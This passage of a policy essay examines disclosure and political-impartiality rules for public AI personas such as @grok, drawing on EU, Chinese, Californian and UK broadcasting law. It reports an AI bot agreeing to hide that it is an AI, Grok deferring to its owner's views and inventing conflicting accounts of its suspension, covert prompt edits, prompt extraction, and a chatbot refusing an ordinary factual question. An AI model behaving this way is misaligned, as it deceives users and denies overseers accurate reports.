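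No notice is necessary if the AI is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, so operators of even famous personas such as Grok have little scope to rely on it. It expects "almost no doubt left", and it rules the exception out where the general public can use the system and children, elderly people or others may find its nature less obvious. Its examples of obvious cases include coding tools for professional developers and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. It also notes that people who know chatbots exist may not recognise one when they encounter it.

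This notice is for people who interact with the system. For bystanders, the deployer has a separate duty to label deep fakes and any AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission says this duty doesn't cover a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. When @grok posts the same summary in an open thread, anyone can read it, so it very probably counts as published and needs a label that every reader can see. The law exempts text that a human has properly reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, but automatic replies can't meet that condition. A public joke about someone's haircut seems to need no label for bystanders, because it is neither a deep fake nor a matter of public interest. An operator would do better to label every reply than to have software decide which ones need it.

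The Act's definition of a deep fake is wider than the everyday one. It refers to content that resembles "existing" people, which the Commission takes to include people who could plausibly exist. N3on's AI double plainly counts, and so does Aitana López, although she depicts no real person. Neuro-sama's cartoon figure probably doesn't, but its conversations with viewers still require the notice. Deployers have to consider everyone likely to see the content, including children, and can't rely on what an average adult would spot.

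Art, satire and fiction still need a label, but it can be discreet enough to leave the work enjoyable. The audience must also be able to tell that the work is fiction or satire. A realistic synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product doesn't qualify for this lighter rule. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies, so a comic AI newsreader who reports real events needs the full label.

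Each person must receive the disclosure by their first exposure to the persona. Viewers can join a livestream at any moment, and the Commission considers an opening announcement inadequate if people will foreseeably miss it. The simplest solution is a permanent label in a corner of the screen.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) put off formal adoption until all the translations were available, and most were on the Commission's website by November.

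Article 50 requires little disclosure of who controls a persona. The Commission wants AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as bookings or correspondence, to disclose the person they act for. Whether an account that only answers questions is an agent is debatable. Publishers who use the exemption for reviewed text must also make the responsible person or company easy to find. Article 50 does not require an operator to show the audience its instructions to the persona.

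**China.** Four agencies issued the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which distinguish *explicit* labels, which users can plainly see or hear, from *implicit* ones, which are hidden in the file's data. According to *人工智能生成合成内容标识、传播、审核等如何发展?*, a summary by the state broadcaster CCTV, a chatbot's text needs an explicit label at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, or else a prominent one in the interface around it. Video needs one on the opening frame and another around the player.

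A public persona can disclose that it is an AI in its text or in the interface. A notice beside the chat window satisfies the rule but is lost when someone copies the answer elsewhere. The provider's name or code goes into the metadata, where regulators can find it but ordinary readers won't see it.

The duty extends beyond the company that built the model. Linklaters' *China dual track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development* notes that users who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. A service may supply output without a visible label if the customer requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the service must keep records of the arrangement for at least six months. An operator that rents someone else's model can therefore bear the whole duty.

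China may soon require more of personas with a face. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* describes an April 2026 draft that would require a sign with the words "digital human" to stay on screen for as long as the figure does. This would inform people who tune in late, who would miss a label shown only on the opening frame.

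The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), known as a bot disclosure law, prohibits undisclosed bots only in narrow circumstances. It defines a bot as an online account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Using one is illegal only if the user intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message, and to promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law puts no duty on platforms.

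A persona could pretend to be a lonely student for months without breaking this law, as long as it didn't sell anything or try to influence an election. In 2025, Assembly Member Lori Wilson tried to close this gap with a bill that would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction and answer truthfully when asked (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410 (Wilson)*). A committee held the bill back that August, according to the status line of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

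California has also passed a companion chatbot law and an AI Transparency Act. The Transparency Act requires visible and hidden disclosures in AI-generated content, and its start was postponed to 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). A summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the act exempts services that offer only games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences that users did not generate. A scripted AI presenter might fit that exemption, but it is less clear whether a stream built around viewers' messages would.

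For an operator with an international audience, putting "AI" in the persona's name and on every picture and video is easier than complying country by country. It provides most of the disclosures the three regimes require and also protects bystanders the laws don't cover.

### What the platforms require

Instagram has the most specific rule. It introduced an "AI creator" label in May 2026 and renamed it "AI-generated profile" on 31 August to make clearer that the person shown isn't human, according to Android Central's *Is it AI?*. In May the company promised that the label wouldn't affect how widely it recommended an account. Accounts that feature an AI-generated person now lose recommendations if they don't carry the label, MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports. The reversal is sensible because an honest operator previously had little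 to gain by adding a label that its rivals left off.

The label appears on the profile and also beside any post that has no AI label, so people who never open the profile can see it. Outlook Business' *Instagram's New AI Rule* adds that Instagram notifies accounts it believes are missing the label, and that they can restore their reach by adding it or appealing. But the penalty mostly reduces reach among people who don't yet follow the account, so an influencer with a million followers can keep posting to those followers without the label.

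The profile label fills a gap in the older rules for single posts. As of April 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, required labels for realistic AI video and audio but not for images, according to its help page. Under that rule alone, a virtual model who posted only images would never have needed a label. The new label still depends on whether the person shown is artificial, so a human influencer who has a language model write all her replies doesn't need it.

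TikTok and YouTube label AI-generated content rather than AI personas. According to *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026), as of October 2026 TikTok asks for its AI-generated content label on realistic posts, and YouTube asks creators to turn on an "altered content" setting. When YouTube introduced this setting in 2024, it put most labels in the expanded description, which many viewers never open, and showed them on the video itself only for sensitive subjects such as elections and health. Neither platform's label helps much with a persona that mainly writes comments.

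X comes closest to naming an operator. Its label for automated accounts, introduced in 2022 when the company was still Twitter, links a bot to the account that manages it by showing "Automated by" and that account's name on the bot's profile. This is useful, though the name may be only a pseudonymous handle. X's developer rules have also required written approval for AI reply bots, which gives the company the odd role of deciding which competitors of @grok may operate on X.

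Twitch's best-known decision about an AI persona, its 2023 ban on Neuro-sama, had nothing to do with labelling.

Apart from X's link to a managing account, these labels don't identify the company behind a persona, and none shows the persona's instructions or when they last changed. The audience can learn that Aitana López is artificial without learning that an agency writes her captions. This may not matter much for a fitness model, but it matters a great deal for an account that people ask to settle political arguments.

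### How Grok's owner changed its answers

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users who asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and opened its reasoning found an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking, and that the company had reversed it.

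Nobody could have detected this edit from a single answer, because a list of prominent spreaders of misinformation looks normal even with two names missing. Users found the edit only because xAI let them see some of the model's reasoning.

On 14 May 2025, @grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that early that morning someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the account's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person, but it promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the account around the clock. The change was easy to notice because it affected unrelated threads, and it might have lasted much longer if it had applied only to threads about South Africa.

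In July, people noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk. When the researcher Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. Willison found no instruction in its prompt to do this, so knowing who owned it was evidently enough to make the model defer to Musk. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, knew which company had made it, and looked for what the company or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. xAI then instructed it not to do this.

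In September 2025, the *New York Times* tried to measure the combined effect of xAI's changes. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions, written by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The paper also reported that on 10 July, after Grok called misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok instead named low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

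The test shows that the operator could change political answers within days, though not always in the direction it wanted. It doesn't show which version was fairer, because a shift to the right can bring an answer closer to the evidence or take it further away. The 41 standard questions also differ from a quarrel on X, where @grok reads the thread as well as the question. But most readers had no reason to suspect that Grok might have answered the same question differently a week earlier, because its name, picture and confident tone had stayed the same.

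### What published prompts reveal

After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can compare versions of a file. Few operators of personas with large audiences have disclosed as much. Outsiders can quote an instruction exactly, see when it appeared, and test the old and new versions to find out what a change did.

The four incidents of 2025 are a fair test of how far this goes:

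- **The February instruction about Musk and Trump** is the kind of line that publication exposes best, provided that the public file matches the one in use.
- **The May edit** would probably have escaped. Someone who bypasses the company's own review is unlikely to stop and update the public copy.
- **The antisemitic posts of July** came after publication had begun, yet, as Willison found, one of the lines that xAI blamed was not in the public files.
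- **The searches for Musk's views** came from no written instruction at all, so there was nothing to publish.

Published prompts are good evidence of what the operator is willing to say it wants. They are weaker evidence of what the persona was told at a given moment, and they reveal very little about what the model learned in training. They also don't show which posts a search returned, what a filter removed, or how prominently the platform displayed the reply.

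Operators sometimes object that publishing a prompt helps people attack it. This objection has some merit for parts that list forbidden words or describe a filter, and an operator can reasonably summarise those. Secrecy offers little protection for the rest, because users are good at getting models to reveal their prompts. The February instruction became public before xAI had published any prompts, and 404 Media obtained the prompts for xAI's companion characters from outside the company.

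An operator can make the public copy of the prompt more trustworthy by having the live system load its instructions from the same file, so that nobody can change one without changing the other. Outsiders would still have to trust that the operator does this unless an independent auditor could check. The operator should also record every change of model, because a new model can alter the answers as much as a new prompt can, and the change doesn't appear in the prompt's history.

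### Asking the persona about itself

People who want to know why a persona said something usually ask the persona. X briefly suspended @grok on August 11, 2025, and when the account returned, users asked it what had happened. It told some of them that X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It told others that the cause was a technical bug, a breach of the rules on hateful conduct, or reports from users. It also accused Musk and xAI of censoring it. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason for it.

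Musk has an obvious interest in denying censorship, so his denial doesn't prove there was none. But Grok's explanations conflicted, and a model has no access to the platform's enforcement records unless someone provides it. Without them, it can only produce a plausible story from its prompt, its training and whatever people are posting about it. The censorship story was the most dramatic, and it was the one that spread. Journalists who quoted it as an admission made the same mistake as those who believed Meta's characters about who had built them.

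Even the question "are you human?" is too important to leave to the model's judgment. The California committee's analysis of the Wilson bill recounts a *WIRED* test of a customer service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI. But when a tester, posing as a dermatology office, worried that a patient might feel uncomfortable, the bot readily agreed that she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". A label that the platform or the operator's software adds stays in place even if a user persuades the model not to disclose. The persona should still answer truthfully when asked, as a backup to the label.

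The persona should refer people who ask about its suspensions, errors or motives to a page that staff write. Saying "I don't know" is accurate and safer than guessing, because other users may quote a guess as a leak from inside the company.

### A model disclosure and change log

The following text is for Juno, an imaginary persona run by an imaginary company. The first line has to appear with every reply, and the rest can go on the profile.

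> **Juno (AI), run by Harbour Media**
>
> Juno is an AI character. Harbour Media Ltd in Dublin runs it and writes its instructions. Nobody checks Juno's replies before they appear, and some will be wrong. Harbour Media belongs to the Harbour Group, which also owns ferries and hotels. You can read Juno's current instructions, every past change and our corrections at [link]. You can reach a person at [address].

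Juno also needs three short answers that the operator has written in advance. When asked whether it is human, it should say, "No, I'm an AI run by Harbour Media." When asked about a ferry company, it should say, "Harbour Media's owner runs ferries too, so bear that in mind." When asked why it posted something strange or disappeared for an hour, it should say, "I can't see the reason. Staff post explanations at [link]."

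The change log should give the old and new wording in full, because a summary such as "improved neutrality" lets an operator describe almost any edit. Emergency and unauthorised edits belong in it too, with the time they began and ended, even if staff can only add them afterwards. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:20 UTC |
| Applies to | Public replies in all languages; private chats unchanged |
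| Old wording | "Answer questions about companies briefly." |
| New wording | "Answer questions about companies briefly. If the Harbour Group owns the company or competes with it, say so first." |
| Reason | A reader complained that Juno had recommended a Harbour ferry without mentioning the connection |
| Proposed and approved by | Audience editor; standards editor |
| Model | Unchanged |
| Test | 200 questions before and after. Juno stated the connection in 11 answers before the change and 194 after it. The six failures were all in Portuguese |
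| Still to do | Correct the Portuguese instruction by 10 November; add a note to the original reply |

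## What broadcaster impartiality rules require and which of them carry over

The UK has one of the most detailed sets of rules on what television and radio broadcasters may say about politics. Ofcom, its communications regulator, publishes them in Section Five of its Broadcasting Code, which binds licensed stations and the BBC. The central standard is *due impartiality*, which means not taking sides, to the degree that suits the subject, the programme and the audience's likely expectations. A broadcaster therefore needn't give every view equal time, and a historical drama has more latitude than a documentary about a live dispute. But comedies and dramas aren't exempt, so under this standard an operator couldn't excuse a persona's political slant on the grounds that the persona is comic.

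### Section Five, rule by rule

The code is strictest about news, which must be duly accurate and duly impartial on any subject (rule 5.1). Other programmes must be impartial only when they deal with a political or industrial controversy or with current public policy. According to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025), a subject can be controversial even if most of a channel's audience agrees about it. Likewise, a subject can be controversial even if everyone who tags the persona in a thread is on the same side.

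The company that holds the licence may not express any opinion of its own on these matters (5.4). The ban also covers its officers and anyone with editorial responsibility, even if they call the opinion personal. News presenters and reporters must keep their views out of the news, but the host of a discussion or phone-in may say what they think as long as the audience also hears other views (5.9). In 2023 GB News, a British news and opinion channel, broke rule 5.4 by campaigning on air to protect the use of cash, though a host could have argued for cash on one of its discussion programmes.

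An AI persona blurs this distinction because the owner writes the presenter's instructions. If xAI puts a political opinion in Grok's system prompt, Grok's answer expresses the company's opinion, and rule 5.4, the rule for owners, is the closer match. An opinion that comes from the model's training looks more like a presenter's own, but the audience has little reason to care about the difference, because the operator chose the model and can replace it. An operator that follows the British code should therefore start from the rule for owners.

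Whatever the format, a programme must not misrepresent views or facts (5.7). If a presenter has a personal interest that could call the programme's impartiality into question, the broadcaster must tell the audience (5.8), and Ofcom expects broadcasters to give presenters a way to declare such interests. A persona owns no shares and belongs to no party, so the interests to declare are the operator's. A programme that puts forward one person's view must signal this at the outset (5.10). Ofcom calls the signal a minimum, and the broadcaster must still include other views. By that standard, describing a persona as "opinionated" in its profile isn't enough.

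On major matters, generally those of national or international importance, broadcasters must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight (5.11 and 5.12). They may spread these views over several programmes if the programmes are clearly linked and timely, and if people who saw the first have a fair chance of seeing the next. In Ofcom's example, a programme at 3 am is most unlikely to make up for one at 8 pm.

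Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 for breaching impartiality rules with *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, broadcast in February 2024, in which Rishi Sunak answered questions from a studio audience ahead of a general election. Ofcom decided that he had a "mostly uncontested platform". GB News argued that it had planned a series with different party leaders, and that Labour put its own appearance on hold once Ofcom announced an investigation. The High Court upheld the fine on 4 December 2026, according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). The judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, said, "There was no plan B." The channel is considering an appeal.

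A persona has to include the main views on a major dispute in the same reply, even if its replies are balanced on average. If a reply account gives one user the case for a tax plan and another user the case against it, the first user never sees the second answer, and neither does anyone who comes across a screenshot of the first. Ofcom accepts a fair summary of a missing view when nobody is available to put it, and a persona can often provide one in a sentence.

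### Regular appearances

The closest existing rule for a persona with loyal followers is a clause in Ofcom's rule 5.9. It lets presenters appear regularly and express views, but forbids them to use "the advantage of regular appearances" to promote those views at the expense of due impartiality. A guest who wants to leave a treaty has one evening to argue for it, while the host is there every night, often picks the subject, has the last word and speaks to people who tune in because they like the host.

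The guidance describes two ways for a broadcaster to fail. A host can bring in opposing views only to dismiss them. Or a host with strong views may have an audience that offers hardly any others, in which case the broadcaster needs a system for getting other views on air. A persona can easily fail in both ways. It fails in the first if it begins every answer on immigration with "some people claim" and then rebuts the claim. The second is a risk because a shortage of dissent is normal among fans. The people in Neuro-sama's chat are mostly there because they like Neuro-sama, and many people tag @grok to get support for their own side. A persona that gives people what they ask for will lean the way its regulars do, even if nobody has instructed it to.

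Ofcom gives no figure for how much promotion is too much. The breaches it lists under this rule include a 2007 Talksport programme presented by the politician George Galloway. It found no breach when Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, presented another host's show on LBC in 2017. Galloway had a regular slot and Khan was a guest, which fits the rule, although two cases with different facts are weak evidence.

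A court may soon have to consider repetition directly. *WIN* (2026), by the campaign group Good Law Project, describes the group's own case against Ofcom over the channel TalkTV. The group had identified 11 programmes in which hosts and guests attacked trans people. More than 21,000 people complained, and Ofcom opened an investigation into one broadcast. In November 2026 the High Court allowed three of the group's four grounds to go forward, including the argument that TalkTV undermined due impartiality by letting presenters keep repeating the same views. The court has not yet ruled on those grounds.

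If the group wins on that ground, Ofcom may have to judge a presenter's output as a whole, which is how an operator should judge a persona's output regardless. A local radio station already has to avoid a "significant imbalance" of views across everything it broadcasts on an issue within an appropriate period (5.13), so one lopsided programme isn't a breach. This is the lightest of the British balance rules, but it suits a reply account well because a small lean shows only across many replies. An operator can also check compliance far more easily than a radio station can, because it has every reply on file.

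### Politicians who present the news

Rule 5.3 bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless there is an exceptional editorial reason. When there is, the broadcaster must make the politician's allegiance clear. Ofcom reasons that audiences know politicians have an interest in promoting a partial view.

In February 2025 the High Court ruled in a case brought by GB News that a programme can't be both news and current affairs, and that rule 5.3, on politicians acting as presenters, covers only news programmes. Ofcom then proposed extending the rule to news in any type of programme, but dropped the plan that October after broadcasters warned of a "de facto ban" on politician presenters (Tobitt, 2025, *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters*). It instead issued new guidance (Ofcom, 2025), which defines exceptional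 circumstances as those the broadcaster can't control or foresee. The guidance also makes explicit that when an MP presents news in another type of programme, their being an MP is likely to count in judging whether the news was impartial. Ofcom also added members of the House of Lords and party representatives to its definition of a politician, and removed activists from it.

Critics think this leaves the loophole open. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, cites an analysis of a week of evening programmes on GB News, where 39 of the 42 subjects covered were that day's news events. He calls the distinction between news and current affairs contrived and says it doesn't exist in law, although the 2025 judgment depends on it. His evidence is still a warning to anyone who hopes to avoid the rules for news by calling a persona a commentator.

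The wording of rule 5.3 has not changed since, but pressure to change it has grown. *Politician Presenters* (Painter, 2026) compared the UK with 37 other countries, most of them European. Only the regulators of Iceland and Malta gave examples of serving politicians presenting news or current affairs on national television, and 34 of the countries prevent or substantially restrict it. In October 2026 the government told Mortimer that ministers were "exploring what action to take" (*Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, 2026).

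A politically partial speaker is unsuitable for presenting the news, even with a fair script. If Diella, the AI that Albania's prime minister made a minister, read an accurate bulletin about public contracts, viewers would still have reason to be wary. A persona that speaks for a government, party or campaign should not present the news. An owner like Elon Musk, who is politically active but holds no elected office, is a harder case, and the rules on owners' opinions and declared interests fit it better than rule 5.3.

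### Gary Lineker and presenters' own accounts

Gary Lineker, a former England footballer, was the BBC's highest-paid presenter and hosted its football programme *Match of the Day*. The BBC's 2019 guidelines gave him more freedom to tweet his opinions than its news staff had. *‘Views my own’ no defence for opinions shared on Twitter* (Tobitt, 2019) reports that the guidelines also warned staff that a disclaimer such as "my views not the BBC's" was no defence. In March 2023 Lineker called the government's Illegal Migration Bill "an immeasurably cruel policy" on Twitter. The BBC asked him to step back from the programme and reinstated him the following week. The head of the BBC acknowledged "grey areas" in its guidance and promised a review, according to *BBC management ‘weakened’ as deal struck to put Gary Lineker back* (The Irish Times, 2023).

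The rules that came out of the review in September 2023 apply to 14 lead presenters on 12 named programmes (Maher, 2023, *BBC says 'flagship' hosts like Lineker and Lord Sugar must be impartial*). While their show is on air, and for two weeks before and after, they may not endorse or attack a political party or criticise the character of a UK politician. They also may not campaign, or comment on matters of political debate during an election. They can otherwise speak about issues and policies, as long as they stay civil. News staff are still under stricter rules.

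The BBC picked the programmes for their regularity, their reach, the breadth of their audience and how long they had been running. A popular AI persona would score highly on most of these. But Lineker had a life and opinions of his own, so the BBC had to weigh his freedom against its reputation. A persona has no private self to protect, because the operator is responsible for every account that speaks in its name. Lineker could also speak more freely outside the football season, but that exception would not carry over to an account that posts replies all year.

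Gary Lineker left the BBC in May 2025 after sharing someone else's post about Zionism that included a picture of a rat, an old antisemitic insult. Newsday reported that he called this a "genuine mistake" and said he should have been more diligent. A reply account constantly translates, quotes and summarises strangers' posts, so its rules have to cover what it repeats as well as the opinions it states in its own words.

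### The United States, France and Germany

Under the *fairness doctrine* of 1949, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to present contrasting views on them. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in *Red Lion* (1969), partly because there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted to broadcast. The FCC abandoned it in 1987, arguing that audiences now had many outlets and that stations were avoiding controversial issues so they wouldn't have to balance them. It deleted the remaining text in 2011. Like those stations, the operator of a persona subject to a balance rule could avoid controversy, by having the persona refuse all political questions.

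A narrower rule, section 315 of the Communications Act, is still in force. A station that lets one candidate appear must offer equal opportunities to rivals who ask within a week. Genuine news programmes and news interviews are exempt. In January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau warned stations not to assume that talk shows qualify for the exemption, and said it had seen no evidence that interviews on any current late-night or daytime talk show did. The next month Stephen Colbert's *Late Show* put an interview with James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, on YouTube instead of on air. Colbert said CBS's lawyers had forbidden the broadcast, while CBS said it had only given legal guidance. Section 315 doesn't apply to YouTube, so the interview could run there without an offer to Talarico's rivals.

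A persona that only answers a question about a candidate wouldn't trigger this rule even on television, because the candidate isn't appearing. The rule does suit a persona that has guests. If a virtual streamer plays a game with one candidate, it should be willing to play with the others.

French broadcasters report politicians' speaking time to the regulator, Arcom. Outside election periods, Arcom reserves about a third of the total for the president and government and divides the rest among the parties according to their political weight. This method does not count opinionated hosts who hold no office. In February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in a case about the channel CNews that Arcom must consider the views of everyone on air, including presenters and commentators. Arcom now also looks for a marked and lasting imbalance between currents of opinion.

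Counting words would be a poor test of a reply account's impartiality, since it would mostly measure what users asked about. If a scandal makes one party the subject of nine questions in ten, that party will dominate the total even if the answers are fair. The court's correction is more useful, because everything a reply account posts is equivalent to a host's own speech.

Germany is unusual in tying a broadcaster's duties to its share of the audience. Its Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 forbids any single private channel to influence public opinion in a highly unbalanced way. It also presumes that a company has dominant power over opinion once its channels reach 30% of annual viewing. Such a company can't add channels, and may have to sell stakes or give airtime to independent producers. The threshold applies only to television, but a persona's share of what people read and hear is a reasonable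 guide to how careful its operator should be.

### The argument for carrying the rules over

Nobody needs a licence to run a persona, so an operator needs a reason to adopt rules written for licence holders. The argument goes as follows:

1. The persona reaches a very large public.
2. Many people return to it and trust it out of habit, so they don't check each answer.
3. Where they encounter it, they hear few rivals of similar standing.
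4. A speaker in this position can tilt public debate without the audience noticing, and therefore owes opposing views fair treatment.
5. The operator should therefore adopt the impartiality rules that suit the way the persona speaks.

A television broadcast puts the same words before its whole audience at once. @grok also has a large daily audience, but it is spread over many different replies, most of which few people see. A slant that runs through many replies therefore reaches a mass audience, even though most individual replies do not.

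Habitual trust is the weakest premise for reply accounts. Few people seem to tag @grok habitually, and some do so to argue with it. Bystanders may see its replies more regularly, but they don't necessarily believe them. Habit is much stronger among the followers of a streamer or companion, though these personas may seldom discuss politics. The premise needs testing for each persona, and an operator that can see how often people return is best placed to do it.

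Whether a persona lacks rivals depends on where someone is reading. Anyone can put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a minute. But inside a thread on X, @grok is the AI built into the platform, and X has a say in which rival bots may reply. This part of the argument is therefore strong for a persona that belongs to a platform and weak for an independent one.

Whether influence creates a duty of fairness is also open to dispute. Few people think a newspaper columnist with a large and loyal readership must be impartial, because readers know they are getting one person's opinion. But people often tag @grok to find out who is right, which is closer to asking a referee. An operator that offers a referee owes both sides fairness even if the audience is small, so offering one seems a firmer basis for the duty than reach. On this basis, a comic streamer can owe less, because what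 is "due" depends on what the audience has reason to expect.

### Scarcity, free expression and false balance

*Red Lion* rested on a scarcity of broadcast frequencies that has no counterpart online, where anyone can open an account. American courts have also refused to treat market dominance as a substitute for scarcity. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers, despite the argument that many cities had only one paper.

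European law relies more on the influence of broadcasting. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio, partly because broadcasting has an immediate and powerful effect. The court split nine to eight, so the reasoning is hardly secure. The objection about scarcity is a good one against a legal duty based on it, but has little force against a rule that an operator adopts voluntarily, because the operator can have other reasons to be fair.

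Partisans have a right to speak, and an operator can argue that its instructions to a persona are its own speech. Barnett, who advises Parliament on broadcasting, calls the conflict between free expression and impartiality phoney. He points out that European human rights law permits restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society". In 2020 the High Court applied that approach to the Russian channel RT and held that letting a television service escape due impartiality even once "would severely harm the quality of political discourse in this country".

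That is a good answer to a licensed broadcaster in Britain, but the conflict is less phoney than Barnett suggests. A rule that makes people air views they reject restricts them, and the European test is whether the restriction is justified. His reply wouldn't work in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a state may not override private platforms' editorial choices to achieve its own idea of ideological balance.

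Most of this concerns what a government may impose, and xAI limits nobody's freedom by telling Grok to be fair. A party or campaign can run an openly partisan persona under its own name. For such a persona, the rule that personal views must be signalled is a better model than the ban on owners' opinions. But the right to be partisan is a poor defence for an operator that presents its persona as a neutral judge and then tells it to favour one side.

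A persona that looks for two sides to everything may create false balance by treating an established fact as an open question. Under Ofcom's guidance, a broadcaster need not always present a view that contradicts established fact. Ofcom gives the scientific principles behind human-caused global warming as an example of a broadly settled issue.

The operator of an AI persona needs a separate accuracy rule, because a rule about balance may not apply to falsehoods on settled subjects. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film that denied that human activity is the main cause of global warming. Ofcom decided that the science was settled and that most of the film therefore fell outside the special impartiality rules. It found a breach of those rules only in the last part, which dealt with policy towards developing countries.

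To decide whether a question is settled, Ofcom considers whether scientists have answered it and whether established political parties or major scientific institutions dispute the answer. Considering parties' positions is risky for a persona, because a party could reopen a factual question simply by denying the answer. A persona would do better to let evidence settle the facts and to balance the views on what to do about them.

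### Whether these regulators cover chatbots

None of these impartiality regimes currently applies to a chatbot or a reply account as such. Ofcom's Section Five binds broadcasters, the FCC's equal opportunities rule covers broadcast stations and some cable programming, and Arcom's count covers television and radio. But an AI presenter on a licensed channel is not exempt. If a British station used one to read the news, the station would be responsible under rule 5.1 for everything the presenter said.

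Regulators do reach some personas through other laws. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act over Grok's sexualised images of people. That act deals mainly with illegal content and protecting children, and doesn't require political balance. Germany's media treaty requires automated posts to carry a label if the account looks human, but doesn't require them to be balanced.

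The BBC may become the first exception, because Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, would extend due impartiality to the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts, including what those accounts repost. If the BBC ran a reply persona from one of these accounts, the draft would probably cover it. Ofcom has reworded the clause on regular appearances to refer to presenters "featuring regularly" in online material. It has also made the way people encounter an item a factor in how much impartiality is due. That factor suits a persona's replies, which most readers find in the middle of an argument. Discussion of election issues would have to stop when polling stations open. The draft tells the BBC to take the personal and interactive nature of online services into account, but it doesn't explain how to apply rules about single "online items"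 to thousands of replies written on request.

### Which rules to adopt

| Fit | Rule | Version for a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers directly | No misrepresentation (Ofcom 5.7) | Describe each side's view in terms its supporters would recognise |
| Transfers directly | Declared interests (Ofcom 5.8) | Mention the operator's stake in any answer that affects it |
| Transfers directly | No politicians as newsreaders (Ofcom 5.3) | A persona that speaks for a party or government doesn't present news |
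| Transfers directly | Established facts need no opposing view (Ofcom guidance) | State the fact and balance the views on policy |
| Transfers directly | Equal opportunities for candidates (US) | If one candidate appears with the persona, offer the same to rivals |
| Needs changing | Wide range of views on major matters (Ofcom 5.11 and 5.12) | Put the main views in the same reply, since most readers see only one |
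| Needs changing | No use of regular appearances to push views (Ofcom 5.9) | Check replies in bulk for a lean, including one picked up from regular users |
| Needs changing | No undue prominence on local radio (Ofcom 5.13) | Apply the test to all replies on an issue over a set period, in each language |
| Needs changing | No opinions from the owner (Ofcom 5.4) | Keep the operator's politics out of the instructions, unless the persona openly speaks for a cause |
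| Needs changing | Personal views signalled at the outset (Ofcom 5.10) | Signal them in every reply, because readers can arrive at any point |
| Needs changing | Presenters' social media (BBC) | Apply the limits all year and to anything the persona repeats |
| Needs changing | No election discussion while polls are open (Ofcom's BBC draft) | Keep a calendar for each country and continue to explain how to vote |
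| Does not fit | Balance across a series of programmes (Ofcom 5.5) | Replies have no schedule and no shared audience |
| Does not fit | Counting politicians' speaking time (France) | The totals mostly reflect what users ask |
| Does not fit | Duty to cover controversial issues (US, abandoned in 1987) | Users choose the subjects |
| Does not fit | 30% audience threshold (Germany) | No agreed measure of a persona's share exists |

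## Writing and testing a rule for political questions

An operator can accept every impartiality rule that suits its persona and still not know what the persona should post when someone asks which candidate is best. The persona could decline to answer, describe the main views, answer the factual parts and withhold a verdict on values, or hold opinions and state them openly. None of these four policies suits every political question, so a workable rule has to match each kind of question with the policy that suits it best.

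### What each policy is good for

Declining works best when the only possible answer is a candidate's name. A refusal is short, nobody can mistake it for support, and the persona treats all candidates alike as long as it refuses every time. Declining does harm when the persona also refuses ordinary questions, as Xiaoice did when it wouldn't give China's population.

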